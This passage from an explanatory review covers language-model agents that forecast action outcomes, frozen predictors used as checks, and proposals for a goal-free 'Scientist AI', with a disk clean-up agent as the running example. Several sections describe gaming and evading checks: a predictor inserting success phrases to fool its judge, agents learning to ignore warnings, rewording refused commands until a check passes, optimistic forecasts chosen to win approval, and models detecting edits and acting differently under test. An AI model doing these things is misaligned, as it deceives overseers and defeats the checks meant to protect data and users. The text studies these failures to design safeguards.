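| True observation, success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
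| True observations, shuffled among the actions | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| True observation, newly seen objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True observations in the notes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and false or misplaced ones lowered it by 7 to 12, so the models did use the notes. The models' own simulations changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points, no more than filler text did.

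The gain from true observations overstates what a better predictor could achieve, because many decisions were about where to look next, and nobody can deduce which closed drawer holds a watch. When the newly seen objects were hidden, a true observation still showed whether the action worked, but the gain fell to about 2.5 points for the two larger models and 7 for Llama.

One decision shows how a simulation can make a choice worse. The agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp, and it was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD. Without notes, Llama rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can at 6.82, so it would have chosen correctly. When asked to simulate going to the garbage can, where the agent already was, Llama described arriving and finding the CD. With that description, the useless move's rating rose to 7.47, the highest of the options. With the game's real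 reply, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04. Llama had described the purpose of the move and then treated that description as evidence that the move would work. A clean-up agent makes the same mistake if it simulates a command by writing the intended result, such as 40 gigabytes freed and no records lost, and then rates the command higher because of it.

### Why the prediction and the score share errors

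Simulations most needed to be right about whether an action was possible. Llama simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had succeeded. When it rated actions without first writing a prediction, it did no better than chance at telling possible actions from impossible ones. It lacked this knowledge as both simulator and scorer, so its written predictions could not help it correct bad ratings.

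Qwen and Gemma simulated only about a quarter of the impossible actions as successful, but even without any notes, their scorers chose an impossible action in fewer than 4% of decisions. Simulation and scoring errors also overlapped. Qwen's simulation missed the failure in 16% of decisions where its scorer had already rated the impossible action lowest, and in 38% of the rest, where a warning would have been more useful. Gemma's figures were 20% and 38%.

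Suppose the clean-up agent overlooks ten of every hundred dangerous commands. If a checker also misses 10%, but its errors are independent of the agent's, it would let about one of those ten through. A checker with the same error rate that misses the same ten commands would let all of them through. Such shared errors are more likely when the checker uses the same weights as the agent with a new prompt.

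Using simulations from a different model can break this pattern if that model has more knowledge, but independence alone is not enough. When Chen and Chen gave Llama Qwen's simulations, Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and its share of impossible choices fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. Qwen's simulations did not help Gemma, which was already about as good as Qwen at recognising impossible actions, and Llama's simulations made both larger models about three points worse.

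### Gains over whole games

Self-simulation did help when agents played complete games. Qwen and Gemma played 134 new games of up to 40 steps. At each step the agent proposed up to four actions, and the program attached a note to each.

| Method | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly, without scoring | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Scoring without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
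| Own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Own simulations, shuffled | 76.1% | not tested |
| True next observations | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen's own simulations raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true observations did. But when Qwen followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. This was twice the 16% rate for first visits without notes, so the predictions included some sensible guesses about where people keep things.

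The recalled notes contained no predictions. For each place the agent might go, they listed what it had last seen there or recorded that it had never been there. These notes alone recovered 6.0 of the 9.0 points. Without notes, Qwen often searched the same places again. In one game it checked shelves 1 to 12 for a watch, then two cabinets and a safe, then all twelve shelves again, and failed. With simulations, it went on to other likely places, found the watch in a drawer and completed the task in 16 steps. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mainly restates information the model already has, at the moment it has to choose. Given only an action such as "go to shelf 3", the scorer has to find the relevant facts in a long history.

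The evidence for this explanation is weaker for Gemma, where recalled notes recovered only 1.5 of 6.0 points. Gemma also did slightly better when it took its first choice, so its simulations only made up for the harm that scoring had done. Each condition had a single run on one text game with predictable rules. The distinction still matters for the clean-up agent, because a reminder that it has already seen customer files in a folder could prevent a loss, but it could only guess at the contents of a folder it has never opened.

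### When the agent decides whether to simulate

WebDreamer's program requires a simulation of every remaining candidate action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent choose at each turn whether to try an action in a simulator or carry it out. The agents were models that read images, and they had to cross a frozen lake, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

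| Model | Tasks with at least one simulation | Success without the simulator | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

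Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect simulator. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered average success further. In many of the failures, the agent repeatedly simulated and changed its plan without making progress. On a separate set of questions about images, agents often used the simulator, a video generator, to confirm their first guess. Even if the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible scene that matched it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several rival hypotheses and compare them.

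These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. The procedure also counted each simulation as one of the agent's limited turns, which probably explains some of the losses. Simulation did help GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where a wrong step means falling through a hole, raising its success rate from 77% to 89%. Still, in the experiment by Chen and Chen, much smaller models made good use of true outcomes when a program displayed the outcome beside every option. A developer who wants the clean-up agent to use a forecast should therefore have the program request it before every clean-up command.

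### What separate prompts achieve

Separate prompts make insulation of use easier to test and enforce. The forecast is text outside the network, so a developer can replace it and see whether the choice changes, as it did with the swapped outcomes. The program can also apply the rule itself by refusing to run the command if the forecast mentions lost records. This blocks the command even if the scorer has learned to ignore bad forecasts.

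The simulator can also be prompted without the goal. WebDreamer's simulation prompt contains the page, the earlier changes and the proposed action, but not the user's objective, which appears only in the prompts for the other roles. Chen and Chen state the task in all their prompts, so their results don't show whether a simulator would be less prone to wishful predictions without it.

Careful prompt wording can reduce missed failures. When Chen and Chen told the models to check an action's preconditions before simulating it, the share of impossible actions simulated as successful fell from 86% to 32% for Llama, from 25% to 11% for Qwen and from 27% to 3% for Gemma. The models' choices hardly improved, but a safety check is meant to stop bad actions rather than rank options, and one based on Gemma's simulations would now stop nearly all of the impossible actions. The instruction can also cause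 false alarms, as Llama began to report a quarter of the possible actions as failures. In the game, the history usually showed whether an action was possible, but the clean-up agent's logs may not show what a folder contains.

None of these measures protects the shared weights from the effects of policy training. RAP, WebDreamer, and Chen and Chen's planner all used models that the researchers did not train further for success at the task. If a developer trained the clean-up agent on whole episodes, GRPO would reinforce a simulated reply of "0 records lost" whenever it led to a rewarded command. Leaving the simulation calls out of the loss would remove that direct reinforcement, but updates to the shared weights would still affect the simulated replies, as they do with masked observations. Keeping the goal out of the prompt would not prevent this either, because a model rewarded for thousands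 of clean-ups can learn to tell from the command alone which reply would lead to reward.

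## Separate and frozen predictors in working agents

With self-simulation, the same weights write the forecast and the command. Other agents have a predictor with weights of its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey models that predict the results of actions as text, and distinguish three degrees of coupling between such a predictor and the policy:

- one language model plays both roles under different prompts;
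- the two roles share a backbone, but each has its own adapter or prompt;
- the predictor and the policy are entirely separate models.

With a single model, both roles share a vocabulary and the developer runs only one network. But prediction errors enter the policy's gradient, and the two objectives compete for the network's capacity, often without anyone noticing. With separate models, a developer can enlarge either one independently and use one predictor for many agents, but their vocabularies can drift apart. If the predictor writes "archive pruned" and the clean-up agent's policy was trained to respond to "records deleted", the warning has no effect. The intermediate design keeps a common vocabulary and gives each role its own training signal, but the developer must balance two losses. This balancing is unnecessary if the backbone is frozen and each adapter has its own loss, because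 no weight is then trained on both.

### Predictors that compare the agent's options

Chae and colleagues found that language models predicted web pages poorly, so they trained a separate world model for their web agent. It describes only what an action would change, since a click usually alters a few elements of a page that may be thousands of tokens long. A value model scores each predicted change, and the program executes the action with the best score. According to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the value model learned from recorded tasks, with each step labeled by the fraction of the task completed, so the third of ten steps was labeled 0.3. With the policy frozen, scoring the predicted result worked better than scoring the action alone.

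In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for research questions. They trained a simulator on real tool calls and replies, and a value estimator on whether each recorded attempt ended in a correct answer. They then used both unchanged with several frozen agents. Averaged over several benchmarks, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 18.8% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 14.2% to 25.2% for a nine-billion-parameter one. RAP, in which the agent's own model does the predicting and scoring, reached 8.0% and 13.9%. Seer's advantage may come from what its two models learned from the recorded attempts, rather than simply from being separate from the agent's model.

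Seer's simulator receives the tool call but not the conversation before it, so the agent's reasoning cannot affect the forecast. With the clean-up agent, this would protect the forecast from a mistaken claim that a folder holds duplicates, but it would also keep the simulator from using a listing of the folder that the agent had just read.

Gao and colleagues use a world model's predictions to train the policy. Their method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the *critic*, estimates the chance of success from each state. At each step the policy samples four actions, the world model predicts the next observation for each distinct one, and the critic values the predicted results. If one of the four actions has the highest value, that action receives an extra advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects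 how reliable such comparisons have been. The policy, critic and world model are separate adapters on one frozen four-billion-parameter model. The world model is trained only to predict what the environment returned, so the reward does not update any of the weights that produce the predictions.

WM-PPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 87.5%, and on the harder ScienceWorld from 39.3% to 52.9%, with about the same amount of real interaction. The finished agent runs without the world model, so a developer has no forecast to inspect or use to block a command.

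*CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the predictor in the running agent. The policy and the world model start as copies of the same backbone. The policy drafts an action, receives the world model's prediction of the result, and may revise the draft. The world model then trains on the actual result, with extra guidance from a teacher version of itself that is given that result. The policy learns from expert and corrected actions instead of a reward. With the smaller of two Qwen models, average success over several benchmarks was 60.15%, compared with 51.52% for the best earlier method. The lead was smaller with the larger model, at 72.11% to 69.53%.

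### A dedicated predictor has a reward of its own

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a predictor trained on more than ten million recorded interactions. It covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and phone apps. The larger version averaged 58.7 out of 100 on a benchmark that compares predicted replies with real ones, up from 54.7 before this training and about level with GPT-5.4. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored.

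In the last stage of the predictor's training, which used reinforcement learning, another language model judged its predictions. The predictor learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without improving the predictions. The developers countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks for correctness. Separating a predictor from the agent therefore keeps the agent's reward from distorting its predictions, but the predictor's own reward can still distort them, and in this case it favoured reports that all had gone well.

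The judging rules also leave a gap that matters for the clean-up agent. The judge requires an exact match for computed results, but only plausibility for files that existed before the episode, because no simulator could determine their contents. A predictor can therefore get full marks for describing an old folder as harmless when it holds customer records.

The developers also used the model as a simulated environment for training other agents, but the missing facts made that training less effective. On one tool-use benchmark, training in the simulator lowered an agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator also received instructions about the hidden state and how to respond at each turn, the score rose to 36.1.

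### World models written as code

A language model can also write the world model as a program. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, give a language model a task description, a list of the fields that make up a state, and ten recorded episodes. The true states stay hidden throughout, and the model writes code for how the world starts, what each action changes, what the agent observes and what reward it gets.

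To test a program, their method keeps many guesses about the hidden state and uses the program to update each guess after an action. It then compares the observation that each guess predicts with the real one and gives the guess a weight proportional to

exp(−d/κ)

where d is the distance between the two observations and κ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. Suppose two equally likely guesses are that a folder has a backup and that it has none. If the first predicts the server's reply exactly and the second misses by d = 2, then with κ = 1 their probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Programs whose guesses explain the episodes well score higher. The language model sees the score and the worst mismatches, and rewrites the code.

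In small grid worlds, Minesweeper, and a block-stacking game, the method did about as well as an earlier method that was shown the hidden states after each episode. It was also competitive with DreamerV3, which had played 330 times as many episodes. It did worse with weaker language models and when the task description carried less meaning.

Engineers can read such a program. They could find the rule that the clean-up command skips folders changed in the past year, run it on test cases, and correct it without affecting anything else. Training the policy cannot alter the program unless the trained agent also repairs it. But code describes rules better than it describes the contents of a particular disk. The survey by Li and colleagues covers environments that address this by storing their state in a database, so that each tool call becomes a query with preconditions and postconditions that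 can be checked. A company could do the same by running the clean-up on a copy of its database and counting the missing rows.

### When the policy outgrows the predictor

A frozen predictor can become less accurate as the agent trains, because training changes which commands the agent asks it about. Suppose a predictor is correct for 99% of plain delete commands and 60% of scripts. If 5% of the agent's commands are scripts and the rest are plain deletes, the predictor is correct 97% of the time. If reinforcement learning leads the agent to use scripts half the time, that falls to about 80%.

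Gao and colleagues measured this *staleness* by keeping WM-PPO's first world model throughout training. To isolate its effect, they used a version of the method in which the predictions train only the policy and not the critic:

| World model | Success on ALFWorld | Success on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained in every round | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Fixed | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Predictions not used, same kinds of episodes | 78.5% | 40.8% |

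The stale predictions were no more useful than no predictions. On ScienceWorld, the fixed model became less accurate as the policy changed. Late in training, among the pairs of actions whose predicted values differed most and whose real outcomes also differed, the action with the higher predicted value had the better outcome in only 53–64% of cases, compared with 88–93% for the retrained model. The fixed condition was run only once, so its exact scores are uncertain.

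Liu and colleagues also found that freezing CoMAP's world model after its first training hurt its predictions more than any other change they tried. Its score for predicting what an action changes fell by 26.9% with the smaller model and 29.1% with the larger. Part of that loss may reflect less training. The decline Gao and colleagues observed is better evidence of staleness, because a lack of further training cannot make an unchanged model worse on unchanged questions.

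Retraining on the agent's own experience keeps the predictor up to date without adding the reward to its loss. But if the clean-up agent learns to avoid database folders, its predictor will get no new examples of what happens to them.

### When the planner finds the predictor's errors

Even when a predictor's forecasts are right on average, the ones an agent selects for being the most favorable are too optimistic on average. Suppose every command has a 10% risk of destroying records, and the predictor estimates that risk as 5% or 15% with equal probability, independently for each command. If the agent picks the command with the lowest forecast and may run it only if that forecast is at most 5%, every command it runs has a forecast risk of 5% but an actual risk of 10%.

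| Commands considered | Average of the lowest forecast | Chance that a command passes | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 94% | 10% |
| 8 | 5.04% | 99.6% | 10% |

The agent doesn't need to be dishonest or trained for reward. Searching through eight commands is enough to make the rule almost worthless.

When the options really do differ, choosing the best forecast helps, but less than it appears to. Let the true values of the options have a standard deviation of τ and the forecast errors one of σ, both normally distributed and independent. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of s = √(τ² + σ²). If mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the best forecast lies on average smₙ above the mean, while the true value of that option lies only (τ²/s)mₙ above it. The difference,

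(σ²/s) mₙ

is the average exaggeration. With τ = σ = 1 and ten options, mₙ is about 1.54, so the best forecast promises 2.18 above the mean and the option delivers 1.09. Zhou and colleagues report a practical counterpart: prediction and scoring errors limited what Seer gained from a wider imagined search.

Reinforcement learning against a fixed simulator searches far more widely than any planner, because it makes thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), the simulator played the agent's user. An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one trained with a more varied user, but its real competence fell. *LOGIGEN* attributes the drop to phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that simulator. More varied simulated users reduced the problem.

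Another defence is to check predictions against actual outcomes. WM-PPO uses such checks to set its weights. In each round, it replays some episodes up to a random step, has the policy take a different action there, and plays both versions to the end. It groups these pairs by how far apart the predicted values were, and a group gets weight only if the actions with higher predicted values have recently led to better results. When Gao and colleagues gave every comparison full weight, the agent improved fastest at first but later no faster than with ordinary PPO.

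Real checks take time, so it helps to know which errors are harmful. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) judges errors by how they change the advantages used in training. Under GRPO, if a simulator wrongly reports "0 records lost" in all eight attempts at a task, all eight may get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the error. If the simulator makes the mistake in only four attempts, training reinforces those four.

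### When the policy ignores the forecast

A separate predictor can stay accurate but lose its influence on the agent. Suppose the predictor warns against 20% of clean-up commands, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a command runs. The agent's average reward is 0.8 if it obeys the warnings and 1 if it ignores them, so reinforcement learning teaches it to ignore them.

Penalising lost records removes that incentive, but may not give the agent a reason to read the forecast. If every dangerous folder on the training servers has "customers" in its name, the policy can avoid losing records by checking names, and the forecast adds nothing to its reward. On a server with different names, it may delete records even when the forecast correctly warns of the loss.

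Gao and colleagues found that a policy can quickly learn to do nearly as well alone as with a predictor's help. A partly trained ALFWorld agent succeeded in 57.1% of games alone and 66.4% when a world model and critic chose among its sampled actions. After one round of training on such choices, the policy alone succeeded in 65.3%. This is efficient, but the policy's weights now encode the judgement about consequences, so later training for reward can change that judgement.

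CoMAP's policy depended on having a forecast. Of the changes to the policy that Liu and colleagues tried, removing the predicted state lowered success the most, by 9.8% with the smaller model and 24.1% with the larger. But removing it also removes text from the prompt, so swapping in false predictions, as Chen and Chen did, would show more directly whether the policy's choices depend on the forecast's content.

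### A frozen copy as a check

The simplest separate predictor is a copy of the agent from before reinforcement learning. The trained agent works as usual, but when it proposes the clean-up command, the surrounding program first prompts the copy to estimate the probability that the command will delete customer data. If the estimate is above 5%, the program blocks the command. A developer who trains with a KL anchor or with adapters already has this copy.

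The frozen copy's probabilities stay as they were before training, so the reward does not distort its forecasts. The program enforces the answer, so the trained policy cannot simply ignore it. Comparing the copy's forecasts with the agent's can also reveal drift, although a difference might mean that the agent has learned something true since the copy was made.

The copy has no access to information that nobody has looked up. Even the world model that Gao and colleagues trained for ALFWorld exactly predicted only 26% of observations that revealed new objects, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what the agent had already seen. The copy also keeps every blind spot it had before training, many of which the agent probably shares, and it won't reflect later changes to the server's software.

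The copy's answer also depends on its input. If that input includes the agent's claim that the files are duplicates, the copy may treat the claim as fact. The program should therefore give the copy only the command and the server's replies, and preferably list the folder's contents itself, so that the agent does not decide what evidence the copy gets.

The check weakens if the agent can search for ways past it. If the check runs during training and blocked commands earn no reward, training favours commands that the copy wrongly approves. A developer can leave the check out of training, but an agent that rewords a refused command until one version passes is again choosing the most favourable of several noisy forecasts. Ending the episode after the first refusal would prevent these repeated attempts.

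Experiments have tested parts of this arrangement. In the ALFWorld test by Gao and colleagues, the base model, without the reward-trained adapter, predicted the results of the trained policy's candidate actions, and a trained critic chose among the actions. The agent succeeded in 61.7% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among its candidates and 66.4% with a trained world model. An unmodified copy of a model can therefore make useful predictions for the trained version. The survey by Li and colleagues also describes a gate that lets an agent act only when a world model predicts success. The gate improved results on web tasks and prevented some catastrophic actions, but its world model had been fine-tuned for prediction.

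Both experiments measured task performance, not how many false forecasts the copy would catch in an agent that had earned reward by making them. A developer could measure this by training the clean-up agent with such a reward, running its proposed commands on a duplicate disk, and counting the resulting losses that the copy predicted but the agent denied.

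## Proposals for a predictor that has no goals

A frozen copy of an agent isn't trained on the agent's reward, but it still learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to build a predictor that never acquires goals, or to use existing predictors in ways that don't give them any. They worry more about forecasts chosen for their effects than about honest mistakes. For example, a capable system might forecast "no data will be lost" because that forecast gets its command approved.

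### Weighing theories by the evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions available to a system). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could only answer questions with probabilities, and its training would give it no preferred outcome.

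Its world model proposes theories of cause and effect. A theory T gets a probability that depends on its length and on how well it explains the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T)

A neural network called the inference machine then answers questions by approximating the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the clean-up agent's logs fit two theories equally well. In the first, a folder holds duplicates and deleting it is harmless, while in the second it holds the only copies of customer records. If the theories are equally long, the probability of data loss is 50%. If the second takes three more bits to state, its weight is one eighth of the first's, and the probability falls to 11%. Ordinary training could leave a network confident in either theory, because both explain the logs.

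The inference machine would learn from examples that the world model generates, so more computation would improve its answers even without more data. But researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on short theories in narrow domains. The search for theories can also miss a good one, which the average then leaves out.

### Separating facts from claims

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build this system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. Its central network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a program sorts the data into facts, such as measurements and proven results, and records of what somebody said. For example, an administrator's note that a folder holds duplicates becomes "the administrator wrote that the folder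 holds duplicates". Whether the folder does hold duplicates is a hidden variable, which the Predictor has to estimate to explain the note.

This gives the Predictor separate ways to express what is true and what people say. It addresses the worry that truth probes detect familiar claims instead of true ones, but it relies on two untested assumptions. One is that hidden facts will usually explain the data better than claims alone. The other is that questions about facts will keep their intended meaning in areas where the training data contain few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the sorting program but give no algorithm for it.

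### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The training objective measures only how far the Predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones given a fixed dataset. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. If a clean-up later destroys records, developers may add that fact to the data for a future Predictor, but they may not use it to choose between versions of the current one.

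The rule excludes the reward that distorts the clean-up agent's forecasts. It also excludes some ordinary business decisions. If a company replaced its Predictor because customers complained about blocked clean-ups, it would be selecting for consequences, even if the training code contained no reward.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

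P(dangerous) ≤ C × F

The argument groups Predictors by how far they are from the correct probabilities. F is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most F times C, so if F is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and F are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

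Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small F might be with an imagined mental-health chatbot that can cause severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. Morris and colleagues changed a model's performance on a whole class of problems by training 13 numbers, so one small shift towards "safe" could perhaps cause many of the 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues accept that F could be much larger if dangerous errors barely affect the training objective. They therefore require training to include many questions about harm, so that it would penalise a general shift towards "safe".

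The theorem also doesn't cover the clean-up agent's most likely accident, deleting a customer's records through a single mistake. It concerns harms that require large or coordinated errors, and excludes mistakes due to too little data or computation.

### The Predictor as a check

A *guardrail* uses the Predictor to decide whether an answer or action may go ahead. It compares the probability of harm with and without the action, using log-odds:

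logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The program blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

With α = 1, an action may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. The guardrail would block a command that raised the risk of data loss from 0.01% to 0.1%, but on a failing disk it would allow one that raised the risk from 50% to 70%. A company would probably want a limit on the absolute risk as well. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a server that is 97% full may crash if the agent never cleans it up.

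Small risks can also add up. If α is 0.1 and each command adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, every command passes, but a hundred of them could multiply the odds by 148. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions, and leave the details to future work.

The original proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other controls that are partly independent of the Predictor. There is little evidence yet of how well the design works. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero.

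### Asking an ordinary language model to predict

*Conditioning Predictive Models* starts from existing pretrained language models. Developers would give such a model a context that useful text is likely to follow, such as the opening of a report by careful database engineers. The model would then predict what those engineers would write.

The paper compares a model's training data to the view from a camera. Developers can specify what the camera shows, but not what is true. For example, they can ask for the likely continuation of a log that contains the line "0 records lost", but they can't directly ask for a world in which no records were lost. The line might be there only because the logging failed.

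The paper also counts reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning, because the ideal result of this training has the form of Bayes' rule. By that definition, an agent trained to write convenient forecasts is still a predictor, but it predicts text from a world in which such forecasts are common. Whether a predictor is safe therefore depends on what developers condition it to predict.

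The paper's main concern is that the model may predict the output of another AI, possibly one with harmful goals. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a technical report being written by a person and 1% to it being written by such an AI. Suppose also that people write a brilliant report once in 100,000 attempts, and the AI once in 100. If a developer asks for a brilliant report, the probability that the predicted author is the AI rises from 1% to 91%.

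Removing AI-written text from the training data could help, but some would probably remain, and a powerful AI could also influence what people write. As a fallback, the paper proposes asking the model for less advanced work. It concludes that conditioning can't safely provide abilities beyond those of any conceivable human society, because the model would almost certainly attribute such work to an AI.

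### Predictions that influence what they predict

A prediction can change the event it describes. Suppose a storage company publishes a daily forecast of whether it will run out of space. If the forecast is low, customers behave normally and the chance of a shortage is 10%. If it is high, they rush to upload their files and the chance is 95%. A published forecast of either 10% or 95% would therefore be correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.0475 for the high one, so a predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do better by publishing the high one, which makes a shortage likely.

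*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictor could favour worlds that are easy to predict in this way, which are not generally good. One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People could commit in advance to ignoring some forecasts, chosen by a random number generator, and the model would predict only those cases. Even then, other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it. The paper therefore argues that it is safer to have the model predict worlds without powerful AI systems.

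Bengio and colleagues instead treat publishing a forecast as an intervention, the remedy that Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion. A published forecast q should satisfy

q = P(event | do(publish q))

If several values satisfy this, as in the storage example, the surrounding program chooses one by written rules that people can inspect. For instance, it could choose the forecast that leads to the least harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a way to settle such ties without discretion.

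A predictor can be accurate and still steer events, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker is left of position 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast would be correct, and the marker would tend to drift towards 10.

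Bengio and colleagues' formal version of consequence-invariance rules out this steering predictor by symmetry. Left and right are equivalent in this world, so the forecasts at positions 5 and −5 must mirror each other. The steering predictor announces 75% at both positions, which breaks the symmetry. But a predictor that steers the marker towards zero satisfies the requirement, because zero is its own mirror image. The requirement also applies only to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces.

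### Reading a network or redirecting it

Other proposals rely on understanding what happens inside a network. In *microscope AI*, an idea Evan Hubinger credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, developers train a predictor and then study the network to learn what it has discovered. People act on that knowledge, but never use the predictor's outputs to make decisions. For example, engineers might learn from the network that the clean-up command skips folders changed in the past year, and add this to the manual.

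For this to work, interpretability tools would have to find knowledge that nobody had thought to look for and put it into words. The probes of 2026 have a much easier task, because researchers choose the property and supply labelled examples. Even then they can miss a lot, as Jerpelea's did in natural-looking text. Testing an agent's choices can recover its world model without reading activations, but it requires running the agent.

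John Wentworth's 2022 proposal to "retarget the search" would change what a network plans for. It assumes that a capable network contains both a general planning process that takes a goal as input and a representation of the concept people want it to pursue. Developers would find both and make that concept the planning process's goal. For the clean-up agent, this might mean replacing "free disk space" with "free disk space without losing customer data".

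For this to work, developers would have to find the right concept, and the plans would have to depend on the goal they changed rather than on habits stored elsewhere in the network. Balcells and colleagues managed something similar for beliefs in a simple setting, but Jayabahu's edits to a lying model made almost none of its answers truthful. These researchers were not looking for a planner with a replaceable goal.

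Networks may also be able to detect such edits. Researchers at LawZero masked or added noise to a model's activations at one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. A network that detected a changed goal might behave differently during testing than in use.

Scientist AI would reduce the need for extraction because its theories would be in words from the start. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge inside the Predictor may never appear in its explanations.

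### When answers select actions

A short program can turn a predictor into part of an agent. The program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each available command is to free 40 gigabytes, runs the command most likely to succeed, adds the server's reply to the next query, and repeats. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that users could do this deliberately or by accident. Its proponents reply that the goal is then in the program, where people can read and limit it, and that the Predictor's weights do not change.

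That reply is convincing about the Predictor but not about the whole system. The program pursues a goal, and because it chooses the command with the highest forecast, it tends to select commands whose success the Predictor has overestimated. Bengio and colleagues also warn that when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, a search for plans may find loopholes in the rules.

The Predictor is also safer as a check on proposed commands than as a source of plans. Asking whether a particular command would delete customer records requires only a factual prediction. If the program instead asks what a successful administrator would do next, the answer describes someone with goals, and the program then acts on those goals.

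The Predictor itself could acquire a goal if developers trained it on the agent's success, perhaps to make its answers more useful. Its forecasts would then earn reward, as the clean-up agent's forecasts do.

### Whether good prediction needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a predictor without rewarding success in the world. This matters because today's language models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and if the best predictors need it too, a goal-free predictor might seem either unsafe or too weak to compete. With a KL anchor, reinforcement learning can even perform Bayesian inference. If the reference model gives each theory its prior probability, β is 1, and the reward is log P(D | T), the log-probability of the data under theory T, the formula for the anchored optimum becomes Bayes' rule. Suppose two theories have prior probabilities of 0.8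 and 0.2, and give the data probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. The optimum gives the theories probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, as Bayes' rule does. If the reward were for convenience instead, the same training would wrongly treat that reward as evidence.

A developer could reward the Predictor for forecasting last year's clean-ups, whose results it can no longer influence. This fits consequence-invariance, provided that the developer also ignores later deployment results when choosing between versions of the Predictor. Bereket and Leskovec did something similar when they rewarded a model for predicting the results of past gene experiments.

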